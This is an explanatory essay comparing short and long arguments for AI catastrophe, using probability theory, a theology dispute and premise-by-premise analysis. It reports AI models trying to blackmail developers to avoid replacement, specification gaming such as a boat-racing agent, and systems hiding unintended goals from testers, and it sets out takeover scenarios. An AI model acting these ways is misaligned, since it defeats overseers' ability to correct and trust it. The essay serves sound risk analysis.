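# Short and long arguments for AI catastrophe: fewer premises or hidden ones?

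## What are the two views of a short argument for AI catastrophe?

An argument for AI catastrophe tries to show that advanced AI could kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the future from them. The usual reasoning is that people will build machines more capable than themselves, that the machines' goals will differ from human goals, and that people will lose the resulting conflict. Some writers state this in a sentence or two, while others divide it into six or more premises and assign a probability to each.

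Some people think a short argument for AI catastrophe is stronger than a long one because it depends on fewer claims that could be false. Others think it depends on just as many claims but leaves some of them unstated.

### One case at two lengths

Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, wrote a version for newcomers. (Linch is Linchuan Zhang, who also posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*.) In paraphrase, the steps are:

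1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will outdo people at almost every task of economic or military importance.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals and act in the real world. They won't just be very good at matching patterns.
3. Nobody can specify what such systems will want, or verify what they will do, as programmers can with ordinary software. Developers can only grow the systems, shape them and hope that the shaping holds.
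4. All this can end very badly.

The fourth step is the conclusion. Linch expands on it later in the essay, arguing that minds that are better than people at achieving their goals, and whose goals differ from ours, will rearrange the world to suit themselves. People might die because the machines attack first to prevent interference, or because the machines' plans leave no room for people.

Five years earlier Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had set out what he saw as the core argument in a long report. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, stated six premises about the period up to 2070. Each one assumes that the earlier ones are true:

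1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world) and strategic awareness (those models represent reasonably well what gaining and keeping power would do for them).
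2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways after deployment than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems run into situations where they do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
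5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

He attached a probability to each premise and multiplied them to get about 5%, a figure he had raised to above 10% by May 2022.

Linch's first two steps roughly cover Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2, though Linch argues from economic and military incentives in the text under step 2 rather than in a separate step. Step 3 corresponds to premise 3. Linch's single line about things ending badly covers premises 4, 5 and 6, the half of Carlsmith's list that leads from an AI with faulty goals to a world that people no longer run.

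The long version is less demanding on one point, though. Carlsmith's argument requires AI that beats the best humans at only some set of powerful tasks, while Linch's requires AI that beats them at almost all such tasks. Carlsmith's premise 1 also combines three properties, so he could as easily have counted eight premises as six.

### The vocabulary

An everyday example can introduce the terms. Anna tells her family she will be home for dinner, because her meeting ends at five and she will catch the 5:30 train.

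- A *premise* is a claim that an argument relies on to reach its conclusion. Anna states two: the meeting ends at five, and she catches the train.
- The *conclusion* is the claim that the premises are meant to support, here that Anna will be home for dinner.
- A *hidden premise* is a claim that the argument needs but does not state. Anna needs the train to arrive on time.
- An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Anna's is not valid as it stands, since she could catch the train and then sit for three hours outside a tunnel. The chance of that sort of thing, with the stated premises true and the conclusion still false, is the *inferential gap*.
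- A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Anna is 90% sure that the meeting will end at five.
- A *conditional probability* is the probability of a claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. If the meeting does end at five, Anna has an 80% chance of catching the train.
- A claim is *conjunctive* if it requires several things all to be true. Dinner on time needs the meeting to end and the train to be caught, and the *joint probability* of the two is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.
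- A claim is *disjunctive* if it requires only one of several things to be true. Anna misses dinner if the meeting overruns or she misses the train or the train breaks down.

Carlsmith's argument requires all six premises to be true, and he calculates their joint probability the same way Anna does, but with more terms. He multiplies the probability of premise 1 by the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, then by the probability of premise 3 given premises 1 and 2, and so on through premise 6.

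### The case for fewer premises

Two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. Each added premise is therefore another place where an argument can fail, and a critic has to refute only one. If three claims really lead to the same conclusion as six, the three are easier to defend.

*The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post, draws on this appeal. Its argument has four steps: people will build superintelligent AI; the AI will pursue long-term goals; people will fail to align it, so its goals won't be the ones they wanted; and such an AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. The post claims that the argument needs only these steps and that none is obviously wrong. Even a reader who gives each step 50% gets a 1/16, or about 6%, chance of catastrophe, which is far too high.

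Now suppose the same reader again gives every premise 50%, but in a six-premise version. The estimate falls by a factor of four to 1/64, or under 2%, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI. Carlsmith himself warns that a verdict may depend too heavily on the number of premises, because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot end above about 53% with six premises or 35% with ten, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

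A long list of premises can also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that the catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three APS properties might still seek power. Multiplying his six probabilities therefore gives only a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. A version of the argument that doesn't mention incentives would also cover systems built out of curiosity.

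Introducing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch complained that earlier introductions had too many extraneous details, relied on overly complex analogies and focused on answering insiders' objections. These are good reasons to write a short introduction, but they don't make its conclusion more likely.

### The case for spelling the steps out

An argument still depends on the premises it leaves unstated. If Anna says only "my meeting ends at five, so I'll be home for dinner", she still has to catch the train. Not mentioning the train doesn't change her chance of being home for dinner, but her family may forget to ask whether she'll catch it.

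Directly after his warning about long lists, Carlsmith added that compressing an argument into very few premises "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too". He also wrote that a possible bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do require many things to go a certain way. A low probability from a long list of premises may therefore be correct rather than an artefact of the list.

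The step from Linch's third premise to the fourth shows what a short argument can leave out. Even if developers cannot verify what their systems will do, it doesn't follow that any system will seek power on a large scale, that people will fail to contain it, or that the failure will spread to all of humanity. Carlsmith spent much of his effort on these questions. He thought it far from certain that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to everyone being disempowered, partly because disasters of that size might provoke recalls, new laws and international agreements. A reader who agrees with Linch's first three premises may not have thought about any of this.

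A premise that looks like a single claim can contain several. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways. The first, for example, is false if the science proves too hard or if humanity bans the research. Someone who thinks only about the science, and finds the progress impressive, will give this premise too much credence, because they in effect assign a probability of 100% to the hidden premise that humanity won't ban the research.

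Spelling out the steps also lets people locate their disagreement. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument that artificial general intelligence leads to ruin, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, replied that people actually come to expect ruin by gradually updating on many lines of evidence, which differ from person to person, rather than through a crisp deductive argument. This is a good reason not to treat any list of premises, long or short, as a record of how someone came to a belief. But a list is still useful because it gives critics something definite to disagree with, and Bensinger went on to supply a structured version.

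The two views conflict less than they first appear to. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* opens by complaining that arguments for AI extinction risk often assume far too much and don't make their assumptions explicit. Its author prefers to assume as little as possible, so he wants premises to be both few and visible, which is consistent with probability theory. The dispute is over whether a particular short argument needs only the claims it states. Its brevity is an advantage if so, but if it also relies on unstated claims, the number of sentences is a poor guide to how many ways it can fail.

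### Different lengths, different conclusions

Published versions of the case also reach different conclusions, which makes their lengths hard to compare. The shortest is probably *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* ("X-risk" means existential risk). It says, in effect, that anyone who regards nuclear weapons, bioweapons or climate change as an existential risk should regard advanced AI as one too, because intelligence produced those dangers and AI will produce more intelligence, faster.

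| Argument | Stated premises | Conclusion | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* | 1, in "if … then" form | Advanced AI is an existential risk | None given |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2 | AI systems will destroy humanity | A few thousand years |
| Linch | 3, plus the conclusion as step 4 | This can end very badly | None given |
| *The Basic Case For Doom* | 4 | There is a non-trivial chance that AI will kill everyone | The next few decades |
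| Carlsmith | 6 | Power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe | By 2070 |

The argument that Cappelen and colleagues analyse has fewer premises than Linch's and a much stronger conclusion. Linch's conclusion, "can end very badly", requires only that disaster be a serious possibility, whereas "will destroy humanity" requires both premises to be true, and each is a strong claim. The long period makes the premises more plausible, because a technical obstacle that holds for thirty years may not hold for three thousand. So does Cappelen and colleagues' broad definition of destruction, which includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

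The four steps of *The Basic Case For Doom*, if all true, imply that AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. But its author doubts each step, giving them credences of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%. The stated conclusion is therefore only that the chance of such an outcome is not trivial. Arguing that one step is probably false isn't enough to refute this conclusion. A critic has to show that the four steps together are too improbable to worry about, or that they leave out something that would make them so.

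A fair test of how length affects an argument needs two versions with the same conclusion. Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his argument in his appendix, where he restated it in three premises and kept the same catastrophe and 2070 deadline.

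## When does having fewer premises make a conclusion more probable?

The probability an argument secures is the lowest probability a reader can consistently give its conclusion after assigning probabilities to its premises. Rewriting the argument can change this minimum, though it doesn't change how likely the conclusion is. Some ways of shortening an argument raise the minimum, and others only appear to.

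### The chain rule

Carlsmith's way of multiplying his six probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, is an application of the chain rule. With an upright bar for "given", the rule is:

P(A₁ & A₂ & … & Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ & A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ & … & Aₙ₋₁)

If all the factors are 0.9, six premises have a joint probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, while three have 0.9³, or about 0.73.

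No factor is greater than 1, so the joint probability can't exceed the smallest factor or the probability of the least likely premise taken alone. Cutting the most probable premises therefore raises the joint probability very little. Suppose an argument has one premise at 0.3 and five independent ones at 0.99. The joint probability is about 0.29, and removing all five of the 0.99 premises would only raise it to 0.30.

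The chain rule requires the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, which people may estimate badly. It doesn't require the premises to be independent, meaning that the truth of some makes no difference to the probability of the others. If the six figures of 0.9 are each conditional on the earlier premises, the probability that all six premises are true is 0.53, whether or not they are independent. If people estimated each figure by considering that premise alone, multiplying the figures is correct only if the premises are independent.

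### When the dependence is unknown

A person may have a view about each premise separately and no idea how they bear on one another. The joint probability still has limits, which Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, give for two claims:

max{0, P(A) + P(B) − 1} ≤ P(A & B) ≤ min{P(A), P(B)}

George Boole and Augustus De Morgan pioneered this kind of reasoning in the 1850s, and Maurice Fréchet formalised it in 1935. Two premises at 0.9 have a joint probability between 0.8 and 0.9. For n premises, the lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is the probability of the least likely premise. Six premises at 0.9 can therefore have a joint probability from 0.4 to 0.9.

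These limits can be derived by counting 100 equally likely futures, with each of the six premises false in ten of them. If all six are false in the same ten futures, they are all true in the other 90. If no two are ever false together, at least one is false in 60 futures, and all six are true in the other 40. If the premises are independent, all six are true in about 53.

The number of premises doesn't matter in the first of these situations, since three premises that fail together also have a joint probability of 0.9. Extra premises lower the joint probability most when each of them fails in circumstances where the others hold.

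### From the premises to the conclusion

The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. It may be more probable, because it can also be true when a premise is false. For example, Anna might miss the 5:30 train but get a lift home. The joint probability of the premises is therefore a lower bound, as Carlsmith's product was. A full estimate would have to add the probability of the other ways the conclusion could be true. If the argument isn't valid, the reader must first subtract the inferential gap from the joint probability, which leaves the probability that the premises and the conclusion are all true.

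Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give a related bound. They define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false, and state that the conclusion of a valid argument can't be more uncertain than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is never greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. If six premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.6, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.4, however the premises depend on one another.

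Adams and Levine add that the worst case is logically possible if every premise is essential, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Ten essential premises, each with a probability of 90%, could leave the conclusion with a probability of zero. The lottery paradox is an extreme example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each claim that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 99.9%, yet together the 1,000 claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

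Adams and Levine point out that people who reason from two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach a very improbable conclusion in this way. This is probably the best formal support for keeping arguments short. But it favours a short version only if its premises are individually about as probable as those of the long version.

A long list of premises is also much less risky if the conclusion doesn't need all of them. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, since that depends on every report. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats holds even if up to 29 people falsely claimed to be Democrats. Bensinger describes people coming to expect ruin through many lines of evidence, which resembles the survey if the lines don't all rest on the same assumption. Carlsmith's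 argument is different because it needs all six of its premises.

### Four ways to shorten an argument

If a valid argument has six independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all six are true is 0.53. An author can shorten the argument by merging premises, dropping a premise that the others already imply, weakening premises, or deleting a premise needed to reach the conclusion.

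The easiest way to reduce the number of premises is to merge them. Joining six premises in pairs with "and" leaves three. If each of the six has a probability of 0.9, each merged premise should get 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the three together have a joint probability of 0.53, the same as before. A reader who gives each merged premise 0.9 because it looks like one claim will arrive at 0.73, and the extra 20 percentage points come only from the wording. Readers could make this mistake with Linch's first step, because it combines the claim that the largest technology companies are trying to build AI that outdoes people with the claim that they will succeed. The first claim is much easier to confirm.

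Dropping a premise that the others imply makes no difference either, although the remaining factors may need adjusting. Carlsmith's fourth premise, that deployed APS systems seek power and do great damage, implies that it is possible to build APS systems, which is part of his first premise. A reader could cut that part without changing the joint probability. But Carlsmith's later probabilities all assume the first premise, so the reader would have to judge them without assuming the part that was cut. Suppose B implies A, A has a probability of 0.9, and B has a probability of 0.9 given A. Then B alone has a probability of 0.81, and cutting A while leaving B at 0.9 repeats the merging mistake. If A comes after B in the list, its factor is 1, and cutting it requires no adjustment.

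Replacing premises with a weaker one makes an argument more likely to hold. Anna's two premises, that her meeting ends at five and that she catches the 5:30, have a joint probability of 0.72. She could replace both with the claim that she catches some train due home before dinner. This is true whenever the original two are true, and also when she misses the 5:30 but catches the 5:45. If she has a 50% chance of catching the later train when the original plan fails, the new premise has a probability of 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.86. The shorter argument makes its conclusion more probable, because the hidden premise that the train runs on time is no more doubtful than before.

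In a longer argument, weakening one premise can make the later ones less likely given that premise, but it can't lower the joint probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives 0.7 to Linch's claim that AI will beat people at almost every important task, and 0.9 to Carlsmith's less demanding claim that it will beat them at some set of powerful tasks. Suppose also that the rest of the argument has a probability of 0.8 if Linch's claim is true, but 0.5 if only Carlsmith's is, because less capable machines are easier to contain. With Linch's premise, the joint probability is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. With Carlsmith's, it is 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.66, even though the probability of the rest given the first premise has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.73.

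Removing a premise that the conclusion never depended on is the limiting case of weakening. Adams and Levine note that irrelevant premises add nothing to the conclusion's uncertainty. But they lower the joint probability of the premises, so removing them raises the lower bound on the conclusion's probability, and the conclusion still follows from the premises that remain.

Deleting a needed premise also raises the joint probability, but it makes the argument invalid. With one of the six gone, the other five have a joint probability of 0.59, about 0.06 higher than before. If the conclusion can't be true without the missing premise, there is also a 0.06 chance that the five are true and the conclusion false, so the chance that the five and the conclusion are all true is still 0.53. With three of the six gone, the joint probability is 0.73 and the chance that the remaining premises are true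 but the conclusion false is 0.20, which again leaves 0.53. The conclusion is then false in 27% of the cases in which the three stated premises are true.

If the conclusion can sometimes be true without the missing premise, deleting that premise raises the joint probability by more than it widens the gap. The difference comes from cases where the conclusion is true without that premise, which were always possible but which the longer list excluded.

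*Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* says that an argument can in principle be made valid by moving all its uncertainty into its premises, but argues that this doesn't reflect how people actually argue. Leaving a gap between the premises and the conclusion is fine if the reader allows for it, but it is a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the stated premises and treat the result as the probability of the conclusion.

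Three premises with a probability of 0.9 each support a conclusion more strongly than six at 0.9 if the argument from the three is valid and each premise, read in full, deserves its 0.9. The shorter argument can meet these conditions when it makes weaker claims or leaves out steps that the conclusion didn't need.

### The dispute over "dwindling probabilities"

Philosophers of religion have argued at length about this arithmetic. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, held that Christian belief doesn't need support from historical evidence, and that the evidence is too weak to provide it anyway. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he introduced the calculation with the example of a party. Paul has a 0.9 chance of being there, and Eleonore has a 0.9 chance of being there if Paul is. The probability that Eleonore is there is therefore at least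 0.81, since she might also come without Paul. If Vonnie has a 0.8 chance of coming given that Eleonore does, and Jim a 0.95 chance given that Vonnie does, then Jim's probability is at least 0.616.

Plantinga then applied the method to a historical case for Christianity modelled on the work of Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who defends Christian belief using public evidence.

| Step | Plantinga's probability, given the earlier steps |
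| --- | --- |
| God exists | At least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| One can sensibly extend Jesus's teachings to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension to the central Christian claims is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The low ends of the ranges multiply to 0.21, and Plantinga got 0.35 from the midpoints. He considered these values generous and concluded that anyone with only this evidence should be agnostic. The main problem, which he called the principle of dwindling probabilities, was that one can't add an intermediate step to one's background knowledge as soon as it looks likely, but has to keep multiplying the probabilities.

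Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, repeated that such arguments show at most that Christian belief isn't wholly improbable. This is weaker than claiming that Christian belief is improbable, because a lower bound of 0.35 is compatible with a true probability of 0.9.

Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, complained that Plantinga formally acknowledged, but then made no use of, the point that the central Christian claims could be true even if some of the intermediate steps were false. For instance, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church Jesus founded even if it wasn't a sensible extension of what Jesus himself taught. Swinburne thought that including these other ways for the claims to be true could make the fall in probability significantly smaller.

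Swinburne also denied that a long argument must have an improbable conclusion. Suppose a random sample of 90 widgets out of 100 contains only red ones. A probability of 0.9 that all 100 are red seems reasonable. By the chain rule, this is the product of ten conditional probabilities, one for each remaining widget, so they must average more than 0.98. If each were 0.9, the product would be about 0.35. The example shows that conditional probabilities can be very high when the steps fit well with the evidence and with one another.

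William Lane Craig, another Christian philosopher, made a similar objection with an example from astronomy. His *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* lists six hypotheses behind the view that Cygnus X-1 is a black hole, including the general theory of relativity and estimates of the object's mass and size. He says that if each had a probability of 0.9, their joint probability would soon dwindle, yet most astronomers think Cygnus X-1 probably is a black hole. Craig concludes that something is wrong with Plantinga's argument. But the multiplication is sound. The example shows only that 0.9 is too low for some of the hypotheses, given the others and all the evidence, or that the conclusion doesn't need all six.

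Timothy McGrew raised a more fundamental objection. In *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) and later work with Lydia McGrew, he argued that Plantinga had confused a claim's probability before some piece of evidence comes in (its prior probability) with its probability afterwards (its posterior probability). Plantinga's figure for the existence of God came from general background knowledge. The case for the resurrection also relies on testimony, and if that testimony makes the resurrection more probable, it makes God's existence more probable too. In *A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection of Jesus*, McGrew and McGrew (2009) describe the support as running in both directions, since evidence for God also makes the resurrection more probable.

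*Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (McGrew 2018) gives a non-theological example. Someone who has never heard of Croatia gets an e-mail from a man named Ante Tiric, who says he lives there and wants to discuss philosophy. The claim that a Croatian called Ante wrote the e-mail implies that there are Croatians, so it can't be more probable than the claim that there are Croatians. Before the e-mail, she would have given the existence of Croatians a low probability, but the e-mail has raised the probability of both claims, so that earlier probability doesn't limit either of them now.

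Plantinga replied in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and the McGrews answered with *On the historical argument* (2006). Accounts differ on how the exchange ended. Craig says that Plantinga agreed with McGrew's analysis and was objecting only to Swinburne's original formulation. The McGrews wrote in 2009 that Plantinga insisted that the inference had to go from God's existence to the resurrection.

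Thomas Crisp later tried to rescue a version of the principle. As Lydia McGrew reports, he accepted that a prior probability doesn't generally limit how probable a more specific claim can become, but argued that the evidence for the resurrection does little to support the bare existence of a god. Even if that evidence were twice as likely with a god as without one, a prior of 0.5 for a god's existence would rise only to 0.67, and the resurrection couldn't be more probable than that. McGrew replied that the evidence might be vastly more likely if there is a god, because it is so hard to explain otherwise. By this stage both sides accepted the same probability theory but disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

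### What carries over to a forecast about AI

McGrew's objection applies to any list of premises that someone fills in from top to bottom. Suppose investigators discover that a deployed AI system has been secretly gathering money and computing power. This bears most directly on Carlsmith's fourth premise, about power-seeking after deployment, but it should also raise the probability of his first, that such systems are possible to build. A reader who settled on 0.6 for the first premise years earlier, and still treats it as the upper limit on the whole argument's probability, is using a prior where the calculation needs a posterior. The reader has to estimate every factor using all the evidence now available, including evidence that seems to concern a later premise.

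Swinburne's further reply to Plantinga helps a forecaster less. He pointed out that a writer can introduce new evidence with each new claim, as a historian can with fresh documents, so that the probability of the whole rises as the argument gets longer. But he conceded that if all the evidence is available from the start, the probability falls as claims are added. Someone estimating the risk up to 2070 is in that position, because the evidence for all six premises is whatever people know today. A critic who thinks Carlsmith's product is too low therefore has to argue that particular conditional probabilities should be higher, or that a catastrophe could happen in ways his premises don't cover.

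## Which steps do short arguments for AI catastrophe leave out?

A reader can find a hidden premise by assuming every stated premise is true and looking for a way the conclusion could still be false. In Anna's case, the train could break down. The same test works on Linch's four steps.

It turns up about a dozen claims. Some follow from what Linch states. Others are widely accepted, meaning that critics of the argument usually grant them. The rest are disputed, meaning that a critic, or a supporter such as Carlsmith, has doubted them. Linch argues for several of these claims in the text under each step, so the essay includes some claims that the four lines leave out.

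### From building AI to AI with the wrong goals

Linch's first step is that the largest technology companies are building AI that will outdo people at almost every important task. This needs two unstated claims, that the research will succeed and that nobody will stop it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have said that building such AI is their aim. Linch's answer to whether they will succeed is "Without anybody to stop them, probably." He supports the "probably" with past forecasts that were too cautious. In 1997, for example, experts expected it to take a century for a machine to beat the best human Go players. He doesn't argue that nobody will step in, and he ends the essay hoping for an international slowdown or pause.

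Both claims are disputed. Cappelen and colleagues found a hidden premise about the possibility of a ban in their two-premise argument. On feasibility, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites writers who doubt that anyone could build AI powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070.

The second step is that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. Step 1 implies part of this, because running a factory or a military campaign takes planning, so an AI that beats people at nearly all such work must be able to plan. It must also understand what money, weapons and influence can do, which is roughly what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

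But an AI could plan well on request and have no lasting aims of its own. Step 2 therefore also requires that people build AI that acts without waiting for instructions. Linch expects this because a drone that plans its own attack will often beat one that waits for a slow human, and an AI that runs a factory is more useful than one that advises the manager. Critics usually grant that these incentives are strong, but they are less willing to grant that the systems will keep their goals over long periods. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that AI agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them.

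Step 3 is that nobody can specify what these systems will want or verify what they will do. This is a claim about what people know, but the last step depends on what the systems want. An employer can't verify what a new accountant wants either, yet most accountants don't steal. Linch fills this gap in his text by concluding that the systems will have "patchwork goals at least somewhat different from human goals".

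The danger from an AI depends heavily on how much its goals differ from people's. Linch writes of minds that want things "different enough" from what people want, and a few paragraphs later of minds that want things only "slightly different". The second premise is much easier to accept, but it gives much less support to the case for catastrophe. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has faulty goals but threatens nobody. He grants that some faults will arise and escape detection, but denies that anyone has shown they will be severe enough to endanger humanity.

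A system with severe faults also has to get past its developers. Linch expects this to happen because AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, and can hide goals their developers didn't intend.

### What "end very badly" requires

Suppose that all three steps are true. Catastrophe could still fail to happen in several ways:

- The systems want something different from what people want, but don't seek much power over people.
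- They seek power and lose, because people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, are strong enough to resist.
- They do some damage, and people shut them down or retrain them before it spreads.
- They take control, but people later regain it, or the outcome isn't bad.

Linch's last line therefore holds only if the systems seek a great deal of power, overcome human resistance before anybody corrects them, and bring about a result that is both permanent and bad. He gives reasons for the power-seeking, such as cooling the whole planet so that data centres run more efficiently, or stopping people from building a rival AI. He bases the claim that the AI would win mostly on its superior ability, and says that the rest follows from "ordinary strategic logic". He says least about correction. He expects developers to fix open misbehaviour but miss the hidden kind, and lists regulation, safety research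 and luck among the reasons for hope.

Linch concludes only that this *can* end badly, so doubting one of these claims doesn't refute him. But a reader who wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe has to consider all of them.

### The same steps in longer arguments

Two other breakdowns help to check this list. The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument, which Thorstad cites as related to Carlsmith's, has four substantive premises: by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it; if people can build such AI, they will; if they do, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it won't try to do what its designers want; and some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, divides the argument into nine claims and maps them onto Carlsmith's six premises.

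| Claim the argument needs | Status | Carlsmith | Dung | Hadshar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI this capable is possible | Disputed | Premise 1 | Premise 1 | Capabilities |
| People have strong reasons to build it | Widely accepted | Premise 2 | Argued under premise 2 | Not listed |
| Nobody stops them | Disputed | Assumed in premise 4 | Premise 2 | Assumed in Timelines |
| It pursues goals over long periods | Disputed | Premise 1 | Not listed | Goal-directedness |
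| It understands what power can do | Implied by Linch's step 1 | Premise 1 | Not listed | Situational awareness |
| Its goals are wrong | Widely accepted for small faults, disputed for large ones | Premise 3 | Premise 3 | Misalignment |
| It looks good enough to deploy | Widely accepted for small faults, disputed for large ones | Premise 3 | Not listed | Not listed |
| It seeks power on a large scale | Disputed | Premise 4 | Premise 4 | Power-seeking, with no scale given |
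| It beats human resistance | Disputed | Premise 5 | In the definition of "capable" | Disempowerment |
| Nobody corrects it in time | Disputed | Part of premise 5 | Discussed under objections | Part of Disempowerment |
| The loss is permanent | Implied if everyone dies, otherwise disputed | Premise 5 | In every premise | Disempowerment |
| The loss is very bad | Disputed | Premise 6 | Not a premise | Existential catastrophe |

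All three writers mention the possibility of powerful AI, its faulty goals, its power-seeking and humanity's permanent disempowerment. Only Carlsmith includes a separate premise about incentives, and only he states that unsafe systems will look attractive enough to deploy. None of them includes a separate premise about late correction, although a reader could easily accept that an AI would seek power and still expect people to catch it.

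Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, despite human resistance. His fifth premise, that an AI that tries will succeed, is then almost true by definition. Readers who take "capable" in the everyday sense of having a fair chance will give his first premise too much credence, because it already implies that an attempt would succeed.

Thorstad lists several ways to deny the claim in the last row, even though it may look too obvious to need stating. Some philosophers hold, for example, that creating happy people does not make the world better, and others hold that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous.

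A longer list can also leave things out. Hadshar's list has more entries than Carlsmith's, but none corresponds to his premise about incentives. She replaces his 2070 deadline with "the not-too-distant future" and drops his threshold of a trillion dollars of damage. She notes that her claims aren't identical to his premises. Two of her nine entries are alternatives. Designers may specify goals that differ from the ones they intended (specification gaming), or an AI may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it afterwards (goal misgeneralisation). Either would be enough for misalignment, so listing both doesn't add another way for the argument to fail.

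Her 2023 review found much better evidence for some of these claims than for others. Specification gaming was well established. An AI that OpenAI rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A health-care system trained to predict costs rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because hospitals and insurers had spent less on them. Neither case was close to catastrophic. Examples of goal misgeneralisation were sparse and open to interpretation, and she knew of no public example of an AI seeking power because of faulty goals. By February 2026, Linch could cite laboratory tests in which AI models tried to blackmail developers to avoid being replaced. Such tests make the power-seeking step more plausible, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI would win or whether people would correct it in time.

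### When a word changes meaning

An argument can also leave out a step by using one word in two senses, an error called equivocation. Suppose Anna has a doctorate in history, and someone argues that doctors can prescribe medicine and Anna is a doctor, so Anna can prescribe medicine. The first premise is true if "doctor" means a physician, and the second is true if it means someone with a doctorate. The conclusion follows only with the unstated premise that everyone with a doctorate is a physician, which is false.

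Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this charge against what they consider the standard argument. They reconstruct it in two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think the two use "intelligence" in different senses. In premise 1, it means general intelligence, the human kind in much greater quantity. In premise 2, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has.

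Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so an AI with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. A Go program would become dangerous only if it could think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that can think of bribery couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

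In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could consider ethical questions, but doubts that this would change its goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers preserving ecosystems instead. It has to judge the change by its only standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. There are exceptions, since a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switched.

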